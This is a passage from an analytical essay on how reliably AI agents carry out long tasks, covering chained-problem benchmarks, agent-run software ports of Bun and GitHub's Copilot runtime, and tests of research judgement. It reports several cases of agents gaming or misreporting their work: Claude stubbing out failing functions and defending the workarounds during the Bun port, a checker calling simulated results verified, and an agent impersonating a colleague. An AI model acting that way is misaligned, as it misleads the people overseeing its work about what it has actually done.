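Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered without reasoning first managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add a list of numbers in any order, so the task does not require 2,176 dependent steps.

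### Chained problems

*R-HORIZON* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) joins math problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before. In one example, the first problem is to count the winning positions in a game. Subtracting 805 from that count gives the number of hours in a second problem, about a woman's morning walk, and the answer to the second problem supplies a number for a third. A model gets credit only if all its answers are right.

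The researchers tested 25 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME, a US math contest, but only 24.6% of chains of five problems. If it had solved each problem in a chain independently and at the same 87.3% rate, it would have solved about 51% of the chains.

Part of the shortfall comes from length. Models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems, and some stopped before reaching the last one. They also rarely looked back, and on more than half of the problems they never rechecked an earlier one. The links between problems caused a further loss. When the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same kind of problems side by side, without links, it still fell short of the prediction, but by much less. The test itself may be flawed, because models sometimes got a late problem right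 after getting an earlier one wrong, which should be almost impossible. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the original problems in training.

A training experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model bears directly on step 2 of the argument, from harder problems to longer work. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 48.3% to 57.9% but lowered its score on chains of eight easier problems from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four raised the same two scores to 62.9% and 50.6%. The model was small, and companies have since trained their agents on much longer tasks, but the result shows that getting better at hard problems doesn't automatically make a model better at long work. It also suggests that the weakness was due to training and was fairly easy to fix.

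In a test of newer models, results departed from the formula in the opposite direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in simulated online services. A typical subtask is to renew an expired login and then fetch a reading from the right address. The longest chains have 20 subtasks, some of which depend on earlier ones. The table compares both tests with the simple formula.

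| Chain | Model | Success on single problems | Predicted for the chain | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 2024 AIME problems | Qwen3-235B, thinking | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Five 2025 AIME problems | Qwen3-235B, thinking | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Five 2025 AIME problems | DeepSeek-R1 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| 20 service subtasks | GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 35% | 72.7% |
| 20 service subtasks, without those that no model passed | All 19 models | 92.9% | 41.4% | 74.4% |

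Some of the difference is due to grading. Wan and colleagues check only the final result and the earlier results it depends on, so an agent can skip some subtasks. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 calls to the service, which means many chains were shorter in practice than their stated length.

Their other explanation is that errors cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands a service in 5% of its runs and then gets everything wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 95%. It would succeed on 95% of subtasks and 95% of whole chains. If errors were independent at the same rate, it would complete only 36% of 20-subtask chains. Real agents are somewhere in between. Feedback may also help. The simulated service answers a faulty request with an error message, but a model working through an *R-HORIZON* chain gets no sign that an earlier answer was wrong.

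In 77% of the failures on these chains, the agent had brought the service into the correct final state but then reported a wrong value or left out a required field. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the simulated services, so they reflect particular tasks more than length. But they show that a long run can fail for reasons unrelated to accumulated error.

### Gradual and sudden declines

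Success can also drop more suddenly than the formula allows. Under the formula, each added step removes the same fraction of the remaining success rate, so the largest drops come first. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used HORIZON, a benchmark unrelated to *R-HORIZON*, to test gradually longer tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They lengthened the tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Success held up fairly well at first and then collapsed. The collapse came earlier in web browsing and robotics than in operating systems and databases.

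A sudden collapse suggests a cause other than a fixed error rate, such as a limit on how many constraints an agent can track. An AI judge, which agreed closely with a human on a sample of 40 runs, sorted the failures by cause. About 72.5% arose during the work, from poor plans, misread instructions or surroundings, and earlier mistakes that grew. The other 27.5% came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such research, also cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages and that coding agents show signs of trouble before they fail, neither of which fits a constant failure rate.

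HORIZON's main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were far behind the best models by the end of 2026. Newer models last longer, but their performance still declines. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D worlds in which events unfold in stages. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as well on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Without that harness, Fable's score dropped sharply at around five steps. Astra in OpenAI's Codex declined least of all. The number of steps an agent can handle therefore depends partly on its harness.

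### Where errors enter a run

Some mistakes do far more damage than others, and counting steps doesn't capture the difference. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

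*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce a study, published in November, of 95 other failed runs. The runs came from six multi-agent systems and mostly involved answering questions with web searches and code. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. In the main collection of 88 runs, this fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a wrong decision that the agent had enough information to avoid, and in 26% it was an invented fact or result.

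Agents usually had a chance to recover. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. In 31% of the runs an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty plan. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back. Restarting from a saved point just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, and a restart would have repeated it.

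These figures probably exaggerate how bad agents are at recovery, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any agent that noticed its mistake, fixed it and finished the task. The errors also appear early partly because the method looks for the first fault and counts any time an agent spends stuck afterwards as part of the run. Claude, an AI model, labelled the runs, and the researchers did not have people check a sample of its labels. In 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, Claude's choice was within one step of the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked.

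The runs also came from older public collections, so late-2026 agents may recover more often. Evidence from GPT-5.4 suggests that the underlying problem lasted at least into 2026. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses and separates ordinary mistakes from those that arise only over many turns, such as using an outdated version of the data. These multi-turn mistakes made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and up to 69% of other models' errors. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

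### Whether a chain behaves like one long problem

Early mistakes spoil later work in a chain of problems, as they do in one long problem, but the solver needs less information from earlier steps. In *R-HORIZON*, the model needs only one number from the second problem to solve the third, not the reasoning that produced it. In the more extreme case of MAKER, the million moves form a longer chain of dependent steps than most human projects, yet each copy of the model needed to know only the strategy, the current position and the last move.

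In a long research problem, the solver has to work out the steps and change the plan when an early choice turns out to be wrong. The agents in the 95 failed runs did not change their plans in this way. Greater reliability on chains is good evidence that models can carry out a known plan for longer, but weak evidence that they can correct a plan of their own as they go.

Chains can also make models look worse than they would be on a real project. One wrong answer fails an entire *R-HORIZON* chain, while a project can still succeed after hundreds of mistakes if someone finds them in time. To test long work more realistically, researchers could plant a plausible but false assumption early in a task, introduce evidence against it much later, and count how often an agent drops the assumption and redoes the work that relied on it.

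## Large software projects carried out by AI agents

In 2026 several companies used agents for software projects that would have taken a team of people a year or more. These projects were far longer than the tasks in METR's tests, where even the best models that spring had a 50% time horizon measured in hours. Two of the best-documented cases are ports, in which agents translated an existing program into another programming language.

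### Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner, the Anthropic employee whose prompts led to the new bound on zeta zeros, began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Memory management mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler rejects code that contains them.

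*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust over 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimated that the port would otherwise have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, so he would never have attempted it without AI.

Sumner made two decisions at the start: to convert everything at once, and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded that in a second file. After a trial on three of the 1,448 source files, the port went through five stages:

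1. Translate every file. None of the code worked at this point.
2. Fix about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time.
3. Get Bun's main commands to run.
4. Run Bun's existing tests and fix the failures, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.
5. Remove duplicated code and clean up the rest.

At each stage, a script assigned the files, packages or failing tests. One copy of Claude did the work, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once. The reviewers saw only the changed lines and were told to assume the changes were wrong. One reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors, freed memory that another library was still going to use.

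Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days but does not say how often he intervened. When he saw a repeated mistake, he usually had Claude change the instructions for the whole loop instead of correcting the code. For example, two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude were disrupting one another's work with commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when Claude was told to make all the packages compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

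The port depended on tests that Bun's developers had already written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the tests worked on the new version without changes. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Within two days of the first run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code on May 14, after every test had passed on all six platforms. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

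Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked the result of a function call. In Zig the call always runs, but Rust leaves it out of the builds that users get, so a feature that worked for developers broke for some users.

Passing the tests also didn't mean that Bun was ready to release. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found on July 27 that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release and that its bot had 2,475 proposed changes waiting, up from 1,277 on July 9. Lockwood argued that the $165,000 figure left out the test servers and all the work after the merge, and that the total would be approaching $800,000 if the project was still spending $10,000 a day, which is a guess. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen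 lists a series of missed release dates and reports a backlog of more than 5,000.

Bun (2026) announced the first stable Rust version on August 20, more than 15 weeks after the port began. The delay is only weak evidence that the port was bad, because the release also contained many new features. Anthropic's Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. The port took 11 days to pass the tests, but the whole project took much longer.

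### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust took about as long, 14.5 weeks, but users received new versions throughout. The runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, so agents rebuilt the kind of software that agents run on. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the port, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

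Toub's team replaced one component at a time, using an interface between the two languages that let new Rust components work inside the old program. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are merged into the main code. These averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so it never had to switch everything over at once.

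GitHub advertised its port of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer, Toub, and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. No person read all the Rust code, though. Toub reports that the project used about $120,000 of tokens and three weeks of his time, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

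That is very little supervision compared with a few months earlier. In February, Andreas Kling ported part of the Ladybird browser to Rust in two weeks, producing about 25,000 lines. He chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts (Kling, 2026). Better models probably explain part of the difference, and so does the way Sumner and Toub organized the work.

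### How work continues after the context window fills

An agent's context window fills with everything it reads and writes during a session, including its instructions, the code it opens and the output of each command. The agents on the Bun port wrote 690 million tokens before the merge. A million-token context window would hold about 0.15% of that, even if it held nothing the agents read.

A model can also get worse before its window is full. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, call this context rot: as the history grows, the model finds it harder to pick out the information it needs. Harnesses deal with both problems in roughly the same way:

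1. As the window fills, the harness has the model summarize the session so far and then continues from the summary. Alternatively, the agent writes notes to files as it works.
2. For a separate piece of work, the harness starts a sub-agent, a fresh copy of the model with an empty window, and gives it a task and the relevant notes.
3. The new session or sub-agent reads the notes and the code. It can run the tests to see what still fails, and read the version history, a record of every saved change with a short description of each.
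4. It does its part, saves the changes and reports back. The rest of its session disappears.

This worked well for Bun because so much of the information the agents needed was in the code, and the two guides supplied much of the rest. An agent that started on the ninth day could run a test, read the error message and begin without needing to know what had happened on the first eight.

Each handover still loses information. A summary usually keeps the conclusion but may leave out the alternatives that the agent rejected and how sure it was. A later agent may retry a failed approach or treat a guess as an established fact. Sometimes the loss is deliberate. In January, GitHub (2026) gave Copilot a sub-agent for running tests and builds that returns the full output after a failure but only a brief summary after a success. This saves a lot of space, but a warning in a successful build may never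 reach the main agent.

One of the 19 bugs in Bun shows how planned work can be forgotten even when an agent writes it down. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and in the Zig version each block could hold 2,048 names. During the translation, an agent set the size to 64 and left a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase supplied the real value, which never happened. The change lowered the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The script assigned agents to fix compiler errors, such as those caused by missing functions, but the placeholder compiled without an error, so no agent was assigned to replace it.

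Losing the history can also help when an agent reviews work. Sumner kept his reviewers' sessions separate because he thought a copy of Claude that had written some code would be biased towards accepting it. Aletheia's separate verifier works on the same principle.

Ma and colleagues, at Alibaba, built a harness around this idea. It divides the work among three roles:

- A manager keeps a written record of requirements, results and known facts, and chooses the next subtask. It has no access to the computer on which the work happens.
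- An executor carries out that one subtask in a fresh session.
- An auditor inspects the result without being able to change it.

A subtask counts as finished only when the auditor confirms it, so the executor can't approve its own work. After each round, the harness discards the executor's entire history. An audit can catch an early mistake before later work relies on it. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, early mistakes were seldom caught in time.

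The researchers compared this harness with ordinary Claude Code, running both on Qwen 3.7-Plus. Success on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, though some of the gain may come from the extra computing that the manager and auditor use. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks, success rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%, so a well-kept record is far from enough on its own.

### One long project or many short tasks

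By METR's criterion, most of the Bun port was not a single task, because it split easily into independent pieces. Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, or roughly four hours per file for 1,448 files, including debugging. Sumner puts Claude Mythos Preview in the same class as Fable 5, and four hours is well within Mythos Preview's 50% horizon and only slightly beyond its 80% horizon. So the model could probably have completed a typical piece on its own more often than not, and the reviewers and tests caught many of its failures.

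Some of the work was harder to split. Sumner wanted about 100 separate packages, but parts of the old code depended on one another in circles, which Rust doesn't allow between packages. Fixing this required considering the whole program. In a first pass, Claude wrote a plan for where each piece of code should go, which divided the problem into many smaller ones. It moved the code in a second pass.

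Dividing up the project also took judgement, much of it Sumner's. He chose to convert everything at once because he remembered what had worked when he ported similar code by hand at the start of Bun. He also stepped in when the procedure itself was failing, as with the empty stand-ins. Both ports therefore show that agents can write nearly all the code for a year-long project, but not that they can plan one and keep it on course.

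One could reply that this standard is unfair, because human projects also depend on documents and teams. No engineer remembers half a million lines of code. Engineers forget why they made decisions and change jobs, and their successors work from the same kinds of tests, notes and version history that agents use. If a project with 50 engineers counts as long work, one with 64 copies of Claude should too.

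The reply is right about the results, since Bun's users have no reason to care whether any single agent remembered the whole port. But an agent loses its unwritten knowledge at the end of every session, while a human team loses it only when people forget or leave. This does limited damage in a port, because the old code and the tests contain most of what matters. It would do more damage in a project that relied on a sense, built up over months, of which approaches were promising.

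For step 2 of the argument, this means that a group of agents can finish projects hundreds of times longer than one agent could finish in a single session, provided the work can be divided cleanly and each piece has a way to be checked. Agents remain largely untested on long projects that are hard to divide.

### What agents can check their work against

In a port, the old program defines almost everything the new one should do. Engineer's Codex makes this point about rewrites in general, and adds that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behavior. Building new software is harder because people often find out what they want only by trying things.

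The AI agents that set factoring records in September 2026 also started from existing software. An RSA challenge number is the product of two large primes, published as a test of how hard it is to find those primes. An answer can be checked with one multiplication. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted open-source factoring programs to run on graphics chips and used idle machines.

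Agents have built large programs without an existing one to work from. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that began with no human-written code and reached about a million lines in five months.

| Project | New code | Time | Human part | What the agents could check against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | 25,000 lines | 2 weeks | One person, hundreds of prompts | The old version's output, which had to match exactly |
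| Bun | About 780,000 lines | 11 days to pass the tests, over 15 weeks to release | One engineer monitoring until the merge | The old code and its tests |
| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | Three weeks of one engineer's time, plus colleagues | The old program, one component at a time |
| OpenAI's new software | About 1 million lines | 5 months | Three engineers, about 1,500 pull requests | No earlier program |

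OpenAI's project shows that agents can carry out a large software project without an existing program to copy. It took much more human time than either of the large ports, but it is only one case, and it started with an older model, GPT-5.

New research offers even less to check progress against. On the Bun port, Sumner could see the number of failing tests drop from day to day, but halfway through a research project there may be no such number. Even if every experiment ran correctly and every note is accurate, the research question may turn out to be the wrong one.

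## Tests of research judgement where answers cannot be checked quickly

AI research includes work that a program can score in minutes and decisions that experts still argue about a year later. Step 3 of the argument therefore depends on whether training on the quickly scored work also helps a model choose questions, design studies and weigh weak evidence.

### Why training favours fast, automatic scores

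In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a great many scores. Suppose one round of training uses 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each. If a program needs a few seconds to score an attempt, a cluster of machines can score all 16,000 within minutes. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 2,667 hours, which is more than a working year, and training takes many rounds.

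A research direction is even harder to score. The result may take six months to arrive, and that one result reflects hundreds of decisions, so it barely shows which of them were good. Luck also affects the result. If good directions succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 20%, a standard statistical test needs about 290 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A company can save experts' time by training a grader model to imitate their scores. But a model trained to earn high scores from that grader may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

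Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools, though it had too little early data to reliably detect one. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup. WeirdML is also scored automatically, so if that is right, gains on some easily checked tasks don't fully carry over to others.

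### One research project in parts

After Astra's ten proofs in August, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that much of AI research is already checkable, whether or not skill in mathematics extends to work that can't be checked. Researchers have many metrics to improve besides a program's speed, and Mowshowitz thinks these are about as good as the ones for code and cybersecurity, though not as good as those for math.

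A hypothetical project shows how far this argument holds. Agents on long runs often keep a false belief after evidence against it appears. A team decides to train a model to stop doing this and expects the work to take six months.

| Part of the project | What can check it | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose this weakness over others | Whether fixing it makes agents more useful | A year or more |
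| Design a test that plants false assumptions in long tasks | A trial run, then comparison with real projects | Minutes to see that it runs, months to see whether it measures the right thing |
| Write the training code and make it fast | Tests and a clock | Minutes |
| Adjust the training settings | The score on the team's own test | Hours to days |
| Decide what a higher score means | Further tests and arguments among colleagues | Weeks |
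| Decide whether to use the method on the company's largest model | The full-sized training run | Months |

Current agents are well suited to writing code and adjusting settings. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, measured how much a better model helps with such work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6.

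The results can have more than one explanation. If a model's score on the planted-assumption test rises from 40% to 70%, the model may have learned to drop false beliefs, or it may have learned to spot planted ones, perhaps because the test always puts them in the first paragraph. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations, though a further experiment could if someone thought to run it.

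If the checkable parts take people 16 of the project's 26 weeks, and agents do them ten times faster, the whole project takes 11.6 weeks, which is 2.2 times as fast. Even if the checkable parts took no time, it would be only 2.6 times as fast. Mowshowitz's argument therefore supports a considerable speed-up without any carry-over, but not full automation, which would also require agents to do the other ten weeks of work.

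Those ten weeks probably contain the hardest decisions. Researchers usually run an experiment if it can settle a question in an afternoon, so the questions they keep arguing about are mostly ones that no quick experiment can settle.

### Designing evaluations

METR tested two kinds of judgement in its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The planted-assumption test would be one such design. A program can confirm that an evaluation runs, but it takes judgement to tell whether the evaluation measures an ability that matters and whether a model could cheat on it.

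METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. The same article says METR described newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict. The bar may be lower than usefulness, so that a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run, or the first statement may cover only some of the models. Either way, the designs have improved, but the evidence that any of them was good enough to use is weak.

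Newsroom America gives no score for evaluations designed by people, which makes the failures hard to interpret. Researchers presumably drop many of their own ideas for evaluations too. If one in ten human proposals were useful, ten AI proposals of equal quality would include no useful ones 35% of the time.

Designing evaluations matters beyond the time it takes up in a project, because a new evaluation can make it possible to check work that couldn't be checked before. For example, once someone has built a good test of whether agents drop false beliefs, companies can train models on it. People have to design such tests until models can, and a model that designed them well would help extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of work.

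Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One likely reason is the time experts would need for grading. METR's older test takes 1,368 runs per model. If an expert spent half an hour grading each run, grading one model would take 684 hours, or about 17 working weeks. Grades such as "borderline above the bar" also have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

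### Scoring philosophical arguments

In the other judgement task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though Newsroom America doesn't report by how much. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that METR (2026) had used in its September tests of Opus 5.5.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. Cooper and colleagues assume that people can agree more easily on the quality of an objection than on the conclusion. For example, philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. But they can agree that an objection about infinite populations is nearly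 irrelevant if the author has limited the claim to finite ones.

LMCA contains 951 critiques of 442 position texts, on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. For a short text, an expert spends about 5 to 15 minutes rating a critique on seven scales from 0 to 1. One scale measures overall quality, and others measure how central the disputed point is, how strongly the critique attacks it and whether the critique's claims are correct. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the human ones.

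One position text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, since they include beliefs about what people ought to do. Three human raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

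*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used a version of the dataset, gives the formula for turning such errors into a penalty between 0 and 1:

- half of the penalty comes from the error in the overall score;
- a fifth comes from the error in centrality multiplied by strength;
- correctness and clarity count for a tenth each;
- the last tenth covers irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to one issue.

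If the human rater finds a critique very unclear, only the overall score and clarity count. Opus 4's strength rating added 0.18 to its penalty, and its correctness rating added 0.1. An overall score of 0.9 would have added another 0.45, for a total of 0.73.

There is no answer key, so human performance on this task presumably means how well one person's ratings match another's. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and nobody else rated more than 211, so a model does well largely by agreeing with Cooper. The raters also discuss their large disagreements and sometimes add revised ratings, which may make them agree more than independent experts would. Some of the gap between models and people could therefore reflect the views of a small group. But that can't explain the Aunt Dahlia case, where Opus 4 made a plain logical error.

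The choice of critiques also affects the results. Cooper and colleagues deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, which makes the dataset harder for models than an ordinary collection of arguments. But the team's long critiques are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could score well just by recognizing the style. A company that trained a grader on these ratings might end up rewarding long critiques in the team's style.

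In the team's own tests, on models from 2025, more capable models generally judged the arguments better, so general progress seems to help. But letting models reason before they answered usually didn't improve their ratings. Reinforcement learning on math and code had made this kind of reasoning much more effective in those fields, so one would expect it to help here too if the skill carried over. The models may have made poor use of the chance to reason. Opus 4 thought very little before reaching its verdict on Aunt Dahlia, and showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes of this kind.

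Scoring someone else's argument is also only a small part of research judgement, and it takes minutes. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor added that a fuller understanding would take much more work, Newsroom America reports.

### Messy and open-ended work

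METR had noticed a similar weakness earlier. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. This is only one task, but one would expect such mistakes from a model whose training usually supplied the measure of success. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

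In September, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's strong result on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

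METR's first time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had studied the same problem by defining 16 factors that make a task messy, such as irreversible mistakes, resources that each attempt uses up, and no easy way to tell whether one has succeeded. Messiness lowered AI systems' performance more than people's. In a follow-up, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work holistically instead of with an algorithm.

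However, the paper found that AI systems were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that continues, performance on messy tasks will lag by a fixed amount of time. For example, if the time horizon on messy tasks is ten times shorter, it is 3.3 doublings behind, which is about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. But even the messier tasks in METR's set had clear criteria for success, so this finding is weak evidence about work in which experts disagree on what success would be.

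### Whether the skill carries over

OpenAI's researchers expect skills to carry over to research judgement more than these tests have shown so far. The olympiad proofs from Wei's team show that models can be trained to do work that is hard to verify, but a proof can be graded without the delay and luck involved in judging a choice of research direction.

Bubeck argues that OpenAI's training methods aren't specific to math, so progress in other sciences should follow. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he compares models to students, who learn math because it makes them think logically, even if they never write proofs afterwards. But a general training method doesn't necessarily produce a general skill. The same method can improve a model's work in biology if someone can score that work. The comparison with students holds only if logic learned in math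 also improves work that nobody has scored. Opus 4's error about Aunt Dahlia is slight evidence against this, though later models are far better at math and might not make it.

OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning, on giving models more computing power to think, and on proving theorems. In August the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit speculated that these strengths would translate well into AI research and put the company in an increasingly strong position. Mowshowitz doubted it and guessed that Anthropic's specialties matter at least as much. Skill at finding proofs probably helps with the parts of AI research that resemble proofs, such as deriving a faster algorithm, but this doesn't show that it helps with deciding which algorithm is worth having.

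AI systems may also need less judgement than people do. A team that can run only one project every six months has to choose it well, whereas agents can try several directions at once. If an experienced researcher picks a fruitful direction 30% of the time and a model only 10%, a model that tries four directions has a 34% chance of finding at least one. AI got past some of the obstacles that Litt had expected in mathematics in much the same way. Trying several directions works well when a small experiment is enough to tell which is fruitful, but when that takes a full-sized training run, trying four means paying for four runs, and good judgement about which one to try is still very valuable.

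## Measurements of AI research inside the companies

METR's time horizons and the judgement tasks both rely on work designed as a test. AI companies can also measure how well agents do the tasks their own researchers give them. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026, and Google has also published some. METR studied Anthropic's internal data to estimate whether AI had sped up the company's overall progress.

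### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

When OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its "research intern" goal, it also published data on how its researchers use coding agents. The median researcher used them only a little at the start of the year. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day.

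The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday includes the running time of sub-agents that other agents start. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total, so the ratio more than tripled in about ten weeks. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind such figures, and it doesn't claim that its research became three times as fast over the summer. Running time doesn't measure the value of the work, since an agent that retries a broken command all night adds more hours than one that finds a serious bug in ten minutes.

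OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January the largest share of tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of work had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Planning's small share of tokens is weak evidence for this, though, because cancelling a project takes far fewer words than writing its code.

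Researchers now ask each other for technical help less often, which is more convincing evidence because they have no reason to ask fewer questions unless they are getting answers elsewhere. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

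### How OpenAI estimates success

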